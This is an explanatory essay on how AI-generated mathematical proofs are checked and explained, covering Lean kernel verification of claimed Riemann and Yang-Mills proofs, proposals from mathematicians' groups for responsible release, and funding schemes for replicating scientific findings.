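In November 2026 DeMillo and Lipton applied their argument to OpenAI's release, under the headings of specification, regress and utility. For specification they use Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which relates the numbers of vertices, edges and faces:

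$$V - E + F = 2$$

In Euler's formula, a solid's vertices minus its edges plus its faces equals 2, but Euler took it for granted that solids have no holes. The result is 0 for a square picture frame and 4 for a cube with a cavity inside. Mathematicians needed another century of counterexamples to settle on a suitable definition of a polyhedron. DeMillo and Lipton conclude that a machine proof with the wrong definition is "noise masquerading as certainty".

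Lean handles this example better than DeMillo and Lipton allow. As with the mistyped Fermat statement, a definition that admitted picture frames would have made the theorem false, and nobody could have proved it. A definition that is too narrow is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds but covers less than people think. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that provers will "always report *FAILED*" on truly interesting theorems. Anthropic's Fermat proof had already compiled in Lean, and the Riemann proof passed its checks that same month.

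They use "regress" to mean that a checker is itself software, which depends on a compiler and an operating system that also need checking. Their example is a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd N by 3N + 1. Ramana Kumar produced it with AI help and published it on 25 July 2026. The disproof was false, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug, and so did nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written separately. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel.

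DeMillo and Lipton attribute nanoda's failure to shared blind spots. De Moura (2026) writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in Lean's kernel and one in nanoda. Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, but the test used a week-old version. Lean's developers fixed the kernel an hour after receiving the report. OpenAI's Daniel Selsam then used a security-focused AI to find more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught every one. This partly answers Paulson, though these bugs were found by a deliberate search, and de Moura has an obvious interest in defending Lean.

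Lean's distribution has included four additional kernels since October. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that the kernel cannot accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. Another, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into the programming language Rust. A fault in Lean's own compiler might cause con-leche to check proofs incorrectly, but the Rust compiler is unlikely to have the same fault.

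This doesn't end the regress, since the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, but it makes an undetected false theorem much less likely. Certificates are also quick to recheck. Con-leche checks Lean's whole mathematical library, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. After a bug fix, anyone can therefore recheck the old proofs almost at once, whereas a journal can't do the same for papers reviewed by a careless referee.

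DeMillo and Lipton are most convincing on utility. They argue that even if the statement is right and the kernel is flawless, people learn from an unreadable proof only whether it was verified, whereas a readable proof gives them methods they can use elsewhere.

That single bit can still be useful. Number theorists have known for decades that if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds, every composite number $n$ fails a quick test for at least one base no larger than $2(\ln n)^2$. Under that hypothesis, about 106,000 quick tests are enough to determine with certainty whether a 100-digit number is prime. Alpöge's theorem removes the condition, and nobody needs to understand the proof to use the result. The practical gain is small because mathematicians already had other methods that give certainty, but many published theorems assume the same hypothesis.

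Formalisation can also help people understand a proof. The mathematician Peter Scholze had small lingering doubts about a difficult proof of his own, so Johan Commelin led a team that formalised it. According to slides from the Lean project, Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze described Lean as "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is". But that team started from an argument that a person had written, whereas mathematicians had to work backwards from the code to understand the Riemann proof.

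DeMillo and Lipton propose a test in which an AI company chooses one theorem, submits an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and sends somebody who can explain the result and take questions. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so the company would need little more than a person who understood the proof.

### Proofs with readers and proofs without

One AI proof from November 2026 would probably pass. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture with an AI research system. Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone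 through it and understood it.

Having both people and a machine check a proof protects against more errors than either check alone. A reader who knows the subject would probably notice if the formal statement of the theorem were too weak, and the kernel rules out a wrong sign that the reader overlooked. Anthropic did something similar in August for a smaller result connected with the Riemann hypothesis. Two of its mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied Claude's argument while another employee worked with Claude on a Lean version.

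The Riemann proof had only the certificate. Torres reports that on the day it was released, Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. He put the Riemann proof last, behind a readable proof about fluids and a readable but incomplete proof.

The checkers therefore had to rely on the four questions that Buzzard had published eight days earlier, and the first was whether the typed statement was the right one. Lean's library, Mathlib, already contained the hypothesis, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it in print the year before. It concerns the zeta function, written ζ, and reads in ordinary notation:

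$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \neq 1,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \;\Longrightarrow\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The statement includes the condition $s \neq 1$ because the zeta function has no value at 1. Lean requires a function to return a value for every input, so the library assigns an arbitrary number at 1 and the statement excludes that case. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 in the natural numbers for the same reason. Experts had vetted the statement's wording before anyone had a proof to fit to it.

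Next, people had to compile the code, which required about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026). Everyone who reported a successful build got the same file of raw proof terms.

A changed definition somewhere in the 17 million lines could also have made the theorem easier to prove. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a short file that imports only Mathlib and restates the hypothesis. The two tools that confirmed Alpöge's theorem compared it with this file.

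Buzzard's remaining question was whether the proof exploited a bug in Lean. The volunteers ran several kernels on the exported file, 61.6 gigabytes of plain data, so that malicious code in the library could not interfere. Nanoda accepted it in 27 minutes 42 seconds and con-leche in 3 minutes 15 seconds. 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) adds that the main theorems rest on the three standard axioms and contain no placeholders.

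The same article raises some fair complaints. On 22 November the organisers had not published the tool versions and logs, and one set of kernel runs was still going. Claude, which helped find the proof, had also written con-leche, one of the proof's checkers. But a sceptic can ignore con-leche and rely on the official kernel and nanoda.

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), issued on the day of the release, objected that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that the proof was correct, and that nobody could claim to understand it or be responsible for it. The Lean community's checks answered the first objection. The objection about understanding still stands, and mathematicians disagree about whether a company should have a duty to resolve it.

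Readers and certificates catch different faults:

| Fault | Experts reading a surveyable proof | One kernel accepting a Lean proof | The full set of tests used on the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign or false step | Often caught, sometimes missed for decades | Caught, unless the kernel has a bug | Caught |
| Missing step | Often caught | Caught, if someone reads the list of axioms | Caught |
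| Typed statement differs from the English claim | No typed statement to get wrong | Missed | Caught only if people have vetted the statement |
| Altered definition deep in the code | No code to alter | Missed | Caught by comparison with a clean file |
| Bug in the kernel | Not relevant | Missed | Very probably caught by another kernel |
| Error in an accompanying written proof | Often caught | Missed | Missed |
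| Nobody knows why the theorem holds | Readers can find out | Not addressed | Not addressed |

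## Requiring human-readable explanations of AI results

Running one more checker on the Riemann proof would not tell mathematicians why the theorem is true. Somebody has to write an explanation.

A much smaller theorem shows what an explanation adds. The odd numbers, added up in order, give the square numbers: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. To prove this, suppose the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$. The next odd number is $2n + 1$, and

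$$n^2 + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)^2$$

so the pattern never breaks. Lean would accept that argument, but a reader may still think the result is a coincidence. Now draw a square of $n$ by $n$ dots and add a border along two of its sides. The border needs $n$ dots for each side and one for the corner, which makes $2n + 1$, and the dots now form the next square. Someone who has seen the picture knows why the odd numbers are the right ones, and can try the same trick on a cube.

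A rule requiring explanations would have to specify how much explanation is enough, who must supply it and who pays for their time. Mathematicians published three relevant texts in 2026, and only one answers all three questions.

### The Leiden Declaration and the Fields medallists

The earliest is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 June. A working group of sixteen, mostly mathematicians, formed after a conference in Leiden and spent eight months drafting it. Most of its advice is for individual mathematicians, professional societies, funders and governments. The International Mathematical Union, the worldwide federation of mathematical societies, endorsed the declaration.

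The group tells societies and non-profit funders that their standards "might include requiring human descriptions of central arguments obtained by automated tools". It also lists formal verification, cross-checking and outside review before submission as possibilities. No one has to provide a description until a society or funder adopts the requirement. As worded, it would require a person to write the description, and only for the central arguments.

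Elsewhere the group leaves responsibility for correctness and complete references with a paper's human authors. An author who used AI therefore has to spend time on the explanation. This arrangement suits a professor submitting an article, but not a company that posts hundreds of papers and lists itself as the only author. The group concedes that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions.

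In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration criticizing AI companies. OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem three days earlier. One signatory, Terence Tao, had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months before (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*). Tao posted the declaration on 11 September (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*), and Proofs and Prompts counted more than 7,000 signatures a week later.

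The medallists argue that famous problems have served as landmarks. Solving one used to be a sure sign of a new idea, which other mathematicians then studied in talks and simplified until it could go into a textbook. Solutions were a good proxy for understanding because nobody could produce a solution without understanding it, but an AI company can. The medallists also complain that companies rush to announce solutions before anyone has written them up properly, isolated the new methods or cited earlier work.

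Their declaration is an argument about what mathematics is for and contains no rules, so a company could agree with it entirely and still not know what to do.

### What the Advisory Group asks of companies

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) gave companies a list. OpenAI had approached some of its members about an external advisory board. According to AGMAI, they chose to form an independent group instead, and its nine members are unpaid. Martin Hairer (2026) adds in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they have signed nothing limiting what they say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality. He had also signed the medallists' declaration.

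AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September after a survey with more than 600 replies, sorts results by whether a person understands them. If a mathematician fully understands a proof and takes responsibility for it, they should post a preprint, submit the paper to a journal and give talks, as usual. If the people who prompted the AI do not understand what it produced, the company has further duties.

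A company could avoid those duties by having one employee vouch for a proof. The talks make this harder, since specialists in the audience can ask why a step works.

The group wants companies to have a model rewrite each proof as an ordinary paper before release, with a friendly introduction, precise statements and no private vocabulary. Unlike Leiden, the group would let a machine write the first explanation. The members accept that models may not yet write well enough, and want companies to fund mathematicians to finish the job. A machine-written explanation also needs checking against the formal proof, or the two may not match, as happened in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes release.

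Before release, the company should also search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if its model found them independently. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician and member of the group, on ideas that an AI proof had left uncredited. Wood says this "would be professional malpractice" in a person who knew the earlier results. References also save checkers time by showing which ideas specialists have already tested.

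For the release itself, the group wants:

- a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls, with a permanent identifier for each paper and a record of later changes
- the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost
- a formal proof where possible, with a separate file stating the theorem so that others can compare the two, or else a clear note of what remains unformalised
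- an account of how the company chose the problems, and how many of similar difficulty its models failed to solve

The failed attempts matter because published proofs alone don't show how often a model succeeds. Suppose a model solves 40 problems in some field. If it tried 50, a doctoral student should think hard before spending three years on a similar problem, but if it tried 4,000, the student can probably carry on.

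An account of how OpenAI chose its problem would also have helped after the Navier-Stokes announcement. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company started work on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, had been solved. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on closely related questions with Alpöge, publicly asked whether the company had followed a direction it learned about from them. Dated prompts and a history of the project would give outsiders evidence to judge whether it had.

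Finally, companies should pay for people to understand the results, with more money for important and complicated ones. The group would have existing non-profit institutions that know how to distribute grants, rather than the companies, choose who gets the money. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, mentions scholarships and conferences as examples of such funding.

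The group cannot enforce any of this. Its survey drew 600 replies but offers limited support, because respondents chose to take part and the group reports only "a clear plurality" in favour. Still, the list is specific enough for an outsider to tell whether a company has followed it.

### OpenAI's October releases

OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts a week later. It did well at disclosing failed attempts, since it gave the number of problems its model had tried, which puts the success rate at about 9% even counting partial solutions. But that average covers both easy and hard problems, and the group wanted to know about failures on problems of comparable difficulty.

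OpenAI at least partly formalised fewer than half of the papers. The group allows this if each paper states what the code covers. The gaps that Buzzard counted show why that statement is needed.

The choice of repository is harder to defend. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) counts 719 manuscripts in OpenAI's own repository after the three withdrawals. The repository is on GitHub, a code-sharing site that records changes well, but owners can delete their repositories and papers do not automatically get permanent identifiers. A university archive would have solved both problems for almost nothing.

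On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results and tried a different procedure. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says that OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the results. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) lists the shepherds' tasks as reading and verifying the proof, writing a version people can follow, checking the credit given to earlier work and deciding how to release the material.

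The dates below come from 张 (2026), in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*.

| Result | Model's written proof | Lean version | What OpenAI did on 26 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local smoothing conjecture, on how waves focus | 18 October | 19 October | Published both |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, false | 16 October | 17 October | Published the result; three shepherds to check and explain it |
| Existence of Yang-Mills theory | 9 September | 16 October | Held everything back for five shepherds |
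| Existence of quantum chromodynamics | 18 September | 16 October | Held everything back for the same five |

OpenAI posted the waves proof directly because the experts advised it to, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). It used the same method on 6 October.

The company held the Yang-Mills proof for 47 days before saying anything about it, and formalising it took most of that time. Under the group's recommendations, the company could have released the written proof in September, labelled as not yet formalised.

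### Shepherds

OpenAI had already tried something like this on a smaller scale. According to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, outside mathematicians checked an AI proof about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and wrote a companion paper explaining the argument. That would satisfy even the strict reading of the Leiden clause. But it took a team of specialists to do this for one theorem, and such teams could not have covered 722 manuscripts in a few weeks.

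The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a good test of the value of explaining AI results. It concerns puzzles in which a computer must set $n$ yes-or-no switches to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three switches. Trying every setting takes $2^n$ attempts. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps on the worst puzzles, for some fixed $\delta$ above zero. Hundreds of papers used it to argue that problems in biology, databases and other fields have no fast solution. The model's disproof removes that support, but researchers must understand the argument and develop practical algorithms from it before programmers can have faster programs.

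Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis with Francis Zane, agreed to lead the checking with Ryan Williams of MIT. *Message to the TCS Community on ETH* warns theoretical computer scientists that the three researchers' names may appear in connection with OpenAI's release, and invites colleagues to join in. 张 quotes the three as saying that nobody should treat their participation as certification, and that others must be able to reconstruct and question the result. If readers accepted the result because of who checked it, they would again be relying on reputation.

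The five physicists on the Yang-Mills committee had more control and ran into more trouble. Yang-Mills theory underlies the modern description of the forces inside atoms, and proving that it exists as a consistent mathematical object is part of another Millennium Prize problem. David Gross, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in physics, chaired the committee. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the Lean code's definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that they hoped to release the Lean proof the following week. Two days later, Lausson (2026) described growing pressure from mathematicians in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*. The mathematicians would have to wait even longer for the 1,147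 pages of written proof.

The committee's check found problems. In their fourth statement, on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues report that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory in the proof was Yang-Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. They conclude that a group like theirs should hold material for a short, fixed period, much as the preprint server arXiv holds papers for a few days while moderators look at them. They say the group should then release the material with an account of what it establishes.

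But the case for secrecy is weaker than the case for checking. Other specialists could have found the same faults, perhaps sooner, if they had been able to read the files. A label marking the proof as unassessed would have warned everyone else. The committee now mostly agrees. It thinks the physics community should set the policy, ideally through a professional society, because a group should not write the rules it applies. Until that happens, the committee will not delay releases, and on 25 November it published all of OpenAI's remaining material along with the known problems.

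### Who pays, and who controls the money

On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), a charity that funds mathematics and science, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians adapt to AI. EconoTimes reports that the scheme will fund mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research, and that OpenAI pledged $5 million. The $15 million covers "funding and resources", so some of it may be computing or model access rather than cash.

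Euronews' *OpenAI tries to solve mathematician backlash problem by pledging $5 million* (2026) describes OpenAI's share as a pledge to the foundation. That puts a non-profit with long-running grant programmes between the company and the people it funds, which is close to what the Advisory Group wanted. But the foundation is also the companies' partner in the scheme, so the arrangement meets the group's standard only if the foundation picks the recipients and the companies have no vote on which results deserve study or what the reviewers may publish.

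The $15 million is not a large sum. Shared equally among OpenAI's 719 remaining manuscripts, it comes to about $21,000 each, which would pay for two and a half months of a postdoctoral researcher's time if that costs $100,000 a year. Many manuscripts probably need less, but a hard one could take a team years, and the releases have continued. According to Axios, OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the Navier-Stokes problem cost "millions of dollars", which is of the same order as the company's contribution to understanding hundreds of results.

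Money also has to reach people whose careers will benefit from the work. Universities mostly hire mathematicians for new theorems, and a young researcher who spends two years explaining a machine's proof may have none. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which followed a meeting of 32 participants at Harvard on 22 and 23 October, recommends that academic incentives recognise different kinds of scholarly work and that publications make room for exposition. A department could give credit for such work in its next hiring round without waiting for any company.

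The Association for Human Mathematics objects to the whole arrangement. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," it told Euronews. The objection has some merit. The Advisory Group wants mathematicians to lead the development of understanding, but a grant for studying AI results pays specialists to work on problems a company chose. Recipients should at least be free to report that a theorem is correct but uninteresting and not worth further study.

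### Why Gowers did not sign

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, did not sign the medallists' declaration. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, published on 17 September, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and worries that the profession will split into camps. But he does not accept that solving problems is only a means to understanding. Some mathematicians want understanding above all and solve problems to get it, while others want to solve problems and seek understanding because it helps. Gowers thinks this whole range of motives has been good for mathematics, and he does not want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament is wrong.

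He also discloses that OpenAI has given him free early access to models but has never paid him. He adds that his research group in Cambridge tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it, and that the success of language models has removed one of the group's main motivations.

Gowers's argument seems to weaken the case for compulsory explanations, but he is also one of the nine members of the Advisory Group, which announced itself four days after his post and made human understanding its central demand. The positions are compatible because a problem-solver also needs to understand the last proof to find the next one. They would conflict if AI systems kept solving problems without anyone understanding the earlier proofs. In that case, mathematicians who value understanding for its own sake would still want explanations, but a problem-solver might reasonably want the money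 spent elsewhere.

A childhood story in the same post points to a limit that no rule on explanations can remove. At about 11 Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes by writing down the differences between them:

$$1, 8, 27, 64, 125 \;\to\; 7, 19, 37, 61 \;\to\; 12, 18, 24 \;\to\; 6, 6$$

He noticed that repeatedly taking differences between consecutive $n$th powers always leads to the same number repeated, $n! = n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times 1$, which is 6 for cubes. This did not prove Fermat's theorem, but it helped him understand lessons on polynomials much better years later. Reading someone else's account of the pattern would have taught him less. Explanations help people check and use results, but people learn much of mathematics only by attempting problems they may fail to solve.

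Other critics doubt that firm rules will work. Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026), in *AI and Mathematical Research*, hold everyone to the same standards of correctness and verifiability whatever tool they use, but think that blanket bans on AI would only lead people to hide its use. A heavy duty to explain could also encourage secrecy, if a company kept a proof private because the paperwork cost too much. The Advisory Group asks labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. It also says labs should release significant results as soon as possible, and lets them do so before anyone understands the proof. That order seems right, because outsiders can start work on a proof once they can see it, even if it is badly explained.

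### Predictions that have no proof

Most of science has no proofs to explain. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called weights, which a computer has adjusted to fit examples. When a network predicts the shape of a protein, the prediction already has a derivation in a sense, because the program does fixed arithmetic on its weights and anyone with the file could print every step. But the printout would show only that this network gives this answer. A mathematical proof gives readers a reason to accept a theorem because it starts from axioms they accept. The printout gives no such reason to accept the prediction, because the weights are not statements that anybody believes.

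Sometimes a person can replace the network with a real derivation. Train one on the planets' distances from the Sun and the lengths of their years, and it will learn to predict one from the other. Kepler's third law does the same job in one line:

$$T^2 = a^3$$

Here $a$ is a planet's average distance from the Sun, measured in multiples of the Earth's, and $T$ is its year in Earth years. Jupiter's distance is 5.2, so its year should last $\sqrt{5.2^3} \approx 11.9$ Earth years, which it does. The law also follows from Newton's theory of gravity. It would fully satisfy any requirement for a human-readable explanation, and nobody would need the network afterwards.

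A protein's shape depends on thousands of atoms acting on one another, and probably no short formula can predict it. Researchers can still offer explanations that others can test. For example, if a network predicts that a compound is toxic and a paper attributes this to one group of atoms, a checker can first delete that group from the input. If the prediction stays the same, the explanation is wrong about the network. A chemist can then make the altered compound and test it on cells. If the cells still die, the explanation may be right about the network but is wrong about the chemistry. Journals that require explanations should ask for both tests, because a network can rely on accidental patterns in its training data, and should not accept a fluent description of the mechanism supported by neither test.

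Requiring a known mechanism before any prediction can be used would be a mistake. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Patients benefit more from a good trial of a drug than from a good explanation of how it works.

The Advisory Group's demand for reports of failed attempts, by contrast, applies to laboratory science almost unchanged. If a team tests 200 false predictions from a network at the usual 5% significance threshold, about ten will appear to succeed by chance. A paper that describes only those ten, each with a plausible mechanism, will convince many readers. The most useful addition to it would be the results of the other 190 tests.

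## Paying independent teams to repeat findings

Replication, or testing a finding again, can expose results that were due to luck. If a drug paper reports ten successes out of 200 predictions and all ten are false, each has a 5% chance of passing a second test at the same threshold, so there is a better than 90% chance that at least nine will fail. Replication takes laboratory time and earns little credit, so scientists rarely do it unless somebody pays them.

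### What makes a replication independent

In 2024 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, opened a small replication scheme that offered $50,000 per study and paired each applicant with a contract laboratory. The nonprofit Good Science Project objected to the terms as soon as they came out, in *A Tentative Venture into Replication at NIH*. Applicants had to supply the protocols and any unique materials straight away, which only the original scientists could do, so in effect people could apply only to repeat their own work. Congress had asked for something broader, according to the text Good Science Project quotes, which provided $10 million for repeating "significant lines of research" and for looking out for fraud.

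Even this kind of repeat provides some test of the claim, because a contract laboratory has no career stake in the result. But someone who hopes the claim will hold chooses the study and supplies the protocol and materials. A replication becomes more independent as it shares less with the original, including people, money, materials and the AI model.

Scientists learn techniques that they don't write in the methods section, such as how hard to shake a tube. They also know which result they want when they judge whether a cell on a slide is dead. A new team repeating the experiment doesn't have this unwritten knowledge or the same hopes for the result.

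Money affects which results come out. Issues in Science and Technology's *How Research Funders Can Support Replication* (2026) recounts that in 2012, researchers at the drug company Amgen reported that they could confirm only six of the 53 breakthrough papers they had followed up, even when they worked side by side with the original scientists. Amgen wanted to know which findings were true because it was about to spend money on them. But it did not name the papers, so nobody outside the company could check its work.

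Shared materials can carry a mistake from one laboratory to the next. For decades cancer researchers used the cell line MDA-MB-435 as a model of breast cancer, until genetic tests matched it to a melanoma. A second team that ordered the same cells could have repeated the experiment exactly and still been wrong about what it showed.

If the same AI model writes both the original analysis and the repeat, a systematic mistake will probably appear in both. The team repeating the finding should therefore use another company's model, or none. It may have to, because companies withdraw old models. Weech (2026) points out in *Research-grade AI* that nobody can then rerun the work that depended on them.

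Full independence makes a failure harder to interpret, though. If a team changes the cells, the method and the software all at once and the effect disappears, nobody can tell which change was responsible. It seems best for a new team to start with the original materials, and to change the materials and the method only if the effect appears again.

### What earlier projects found

Four large projects give a rough idea of how often published findings survive.

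| Project | What the teams completed | Share that held up |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | 100 studies from three leading journals | About 40% |
| Cancer biology (2021) | 50 experiments from 23 papers, out of a planned 193 from 53 | Fewer than half |
| Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2025) | Valid repeats of 47 biomedical experiments, out of a planned 60 | 15% to 45%, depending on the criterion |
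| SCORE, social sciences (2026) | 164 papers from 54 journals | 49% |

The nonprofit Center for Open Science ran the psychology project with hundreds of volunteers, so its cash cost is a poor guide to what the work would cost a funder.

The cancer project is the better guide to cost. Reason's *The NIH plan to strengthen ‘replication and reproducibility’ will not check anything* (2026) puts its starting grant at $1.3 million and its eventual spending at about $50,000 per paper. The project took eight years and finished about a quarter of the planned experiments. Timothy Errington and colleagues explained why in *eLife* in 2021. None of the 193 experiments was described in enough detail in the original paper for another laboratory to design a repeat. The team had to ask the original researchers, who gave little or no help with about 40% of the experiments. The statistics needed to plan a sample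 size were public for only four experiments. Once laboratory work started, two-thirds of the protocols needed changes, and the team could make fewer than half of those changes.

So missing records stopped much of the work before any experiments began. A laboratory that uses AI agents could avoid much of this with almost no extra work, because the agents can log every step as they go.

The Brazilian project sent each experiment to several laboratories, aiming for three. It chose experiments that used common methods, such as a cell survival test and a maze that measures anxiety in rodents. A committee then rejected about a third of the repeats as invalid, a warning that paid replicators make mistakes too.

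SCORE began because an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wondered whether AI could predict which studies to trust. Zimmer (2026) reports that this required far more data on replication than anyone had. The project grew to 865 researchers, who retested 274 claims and found that 55% held up. The 49% in the table is the share of papers rather than claims. According to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the typical repeat study was large enough to detect an effect of the original size 99.6% of the time, so small samples can't explain most of the failures.

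The effects also shrank, with the median correlation falling from 0.25 to 0.10. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one variable that the other accounts for, so that share fell from about 6% to 1%. Some shrinkage was bound to happen because the teams repeated only positive results, and a result that was positive partly by luck tends to look smaller when repeated. DARPA's grant was $7.6 million, or about $46,000 per paper if all of it went to these repeats.

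All four projects tested work that people published, nearly all of it before AI agents existed. We can therefore infer little from their failure rates about how often AI-produced findings are wrong.

### Two models for a funder

The Dutch Research Council, NWO, was the first national funder to offer replication grants. The psychologist Lakens (2016) traces the fund to a 2012 paper he wrote with Sander Koole on rewarding replication, after which they decided to act on the idea. Editage's *Dutch organization launches world’s first national fund for replication studies* reports a budget of €3 million over three years for repeating "cornerstone research" in social science and health, meaning often-cited work with large consequences. At SCORE's prices, that would pay for 60 or 70 repeats.

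Under this model, scientists propose which findings to repeat and do the work themselves, so the skill of repeating experiments spreads through ordinary laboratories. In *Replication studies in the Netherlands*, Derksen, Meirmans and colleagues (2024) report learning from doing such work that a replicator often has to improve on the original study, even if that means departing from its protocol. They also found that being open about every step is harder than it sounds.

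NIH at first wanted a more centralised approach, with specialist replication centres set up under a new programme called R3PEATS. Reason reports that NIH staff proposed three to five centres in January 2026. By May, the plan in NIH's *R3PEATS* (2026) was for four centres, with $74.4 million over five years. Scientists outside NIH would have suggested important findings to repeat, a steering committee would have reviewed each project, and the centres would have defined beforehand what counted as success. At $50,000 a paper, that money would pay for nearly 1,500 repeats, though the centres would also have had other duties.

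NIH's advisers, many of whom it funds, disliked this. FABBS's *NIH Council of Councils Holds Spring Meeting* (2026) reports two of their worries, that a few institutions would do all the replication and that NIH would end up deciding which findings are strong. Both worries are reasonable, and a funder that audits its own grants also has an interest in its portfolio looking good.

NIH launched the programme in September with $174 million and without the centres. According to Reason, the largest parts are $45 million for "multi-team triangulation" and $44.75 million for networks, and nothing is earmarked for repeating published findings. Aaron Brown, who wrote the article, goes a bit far in concluding that R3PEATS won't check anything. Triangulation normally means that several teams study one question with different methods, and NIH counts this as a form of replication, which it confusingly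 calls "reproducibility". Scientists can also propose repeats under NIH's standing topic *Enhancing Scientific Rigor, Transparency and Replicability*. But nobody now has the job of checking whether a particular published claim is true.

On 8 October NIH (2026) also announced its first office for metascience, the study of how science is done. Neither the office nor R3PEATS singles out findings made with AI. The Simons Foundation's fund pays people to evaluate AI-produced mathematics, which they can do by reading proofs, without repeating experiments. Google DeepMind's call to open public laboratories to people who want to test computational predictions is closer to what is needed for experiments, but it is only a recommendation.

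### The A-Lab and GNoME

In November 2023 *Nature* published two papers on new materials on the same day. Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented GNoME, a system of neural networks that had proposed 2.2 million crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be worth trying to make. Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues in Berkeley presented the A-Lab, a laboratory where robots mix and bake powders while software picks the recipes and identifies the products. They reported that it had made 41 of the 58 novel compounds it attempted in 17 days.

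To identify a product, the A-Lab fired X-rays at the powder. Crystals scatter X-rays at particular angles, producing a pattern of peaks. The software compared the powder's pattern with the one expected from the predicted crystal.

Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues checked the A-Lab's products one by one in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. One problem was that measured diffraction patterns fit the expected ones poorly. Another was disorder. A prediction might put two metals in alternating layers, but in a real powder they may be scattered at random over the same positions, and chemists have often known that mixture for decades. The layered version would show a few extra weak peaks, but the software could report that version even when those peaks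 were missing.

Ceder defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. *Nature* has since corrected the paper, which now reports 36 compounds from 57 targets and no longer has the word "novel" in its title.

The critics settled this by reanalysing the published X-ray data, without remaking any of the powders. This is a robustness check, and it costs far less than a replication. A second A-Lab running the same software would probably have made the same powders, misread them in the same way and confirmed most of the 41. In this case a different method of analysis mattered more than a different team. The critics also had to recognise disorder in an X-ray pattern, a skill that a field could easily lose if software did all the fitting.

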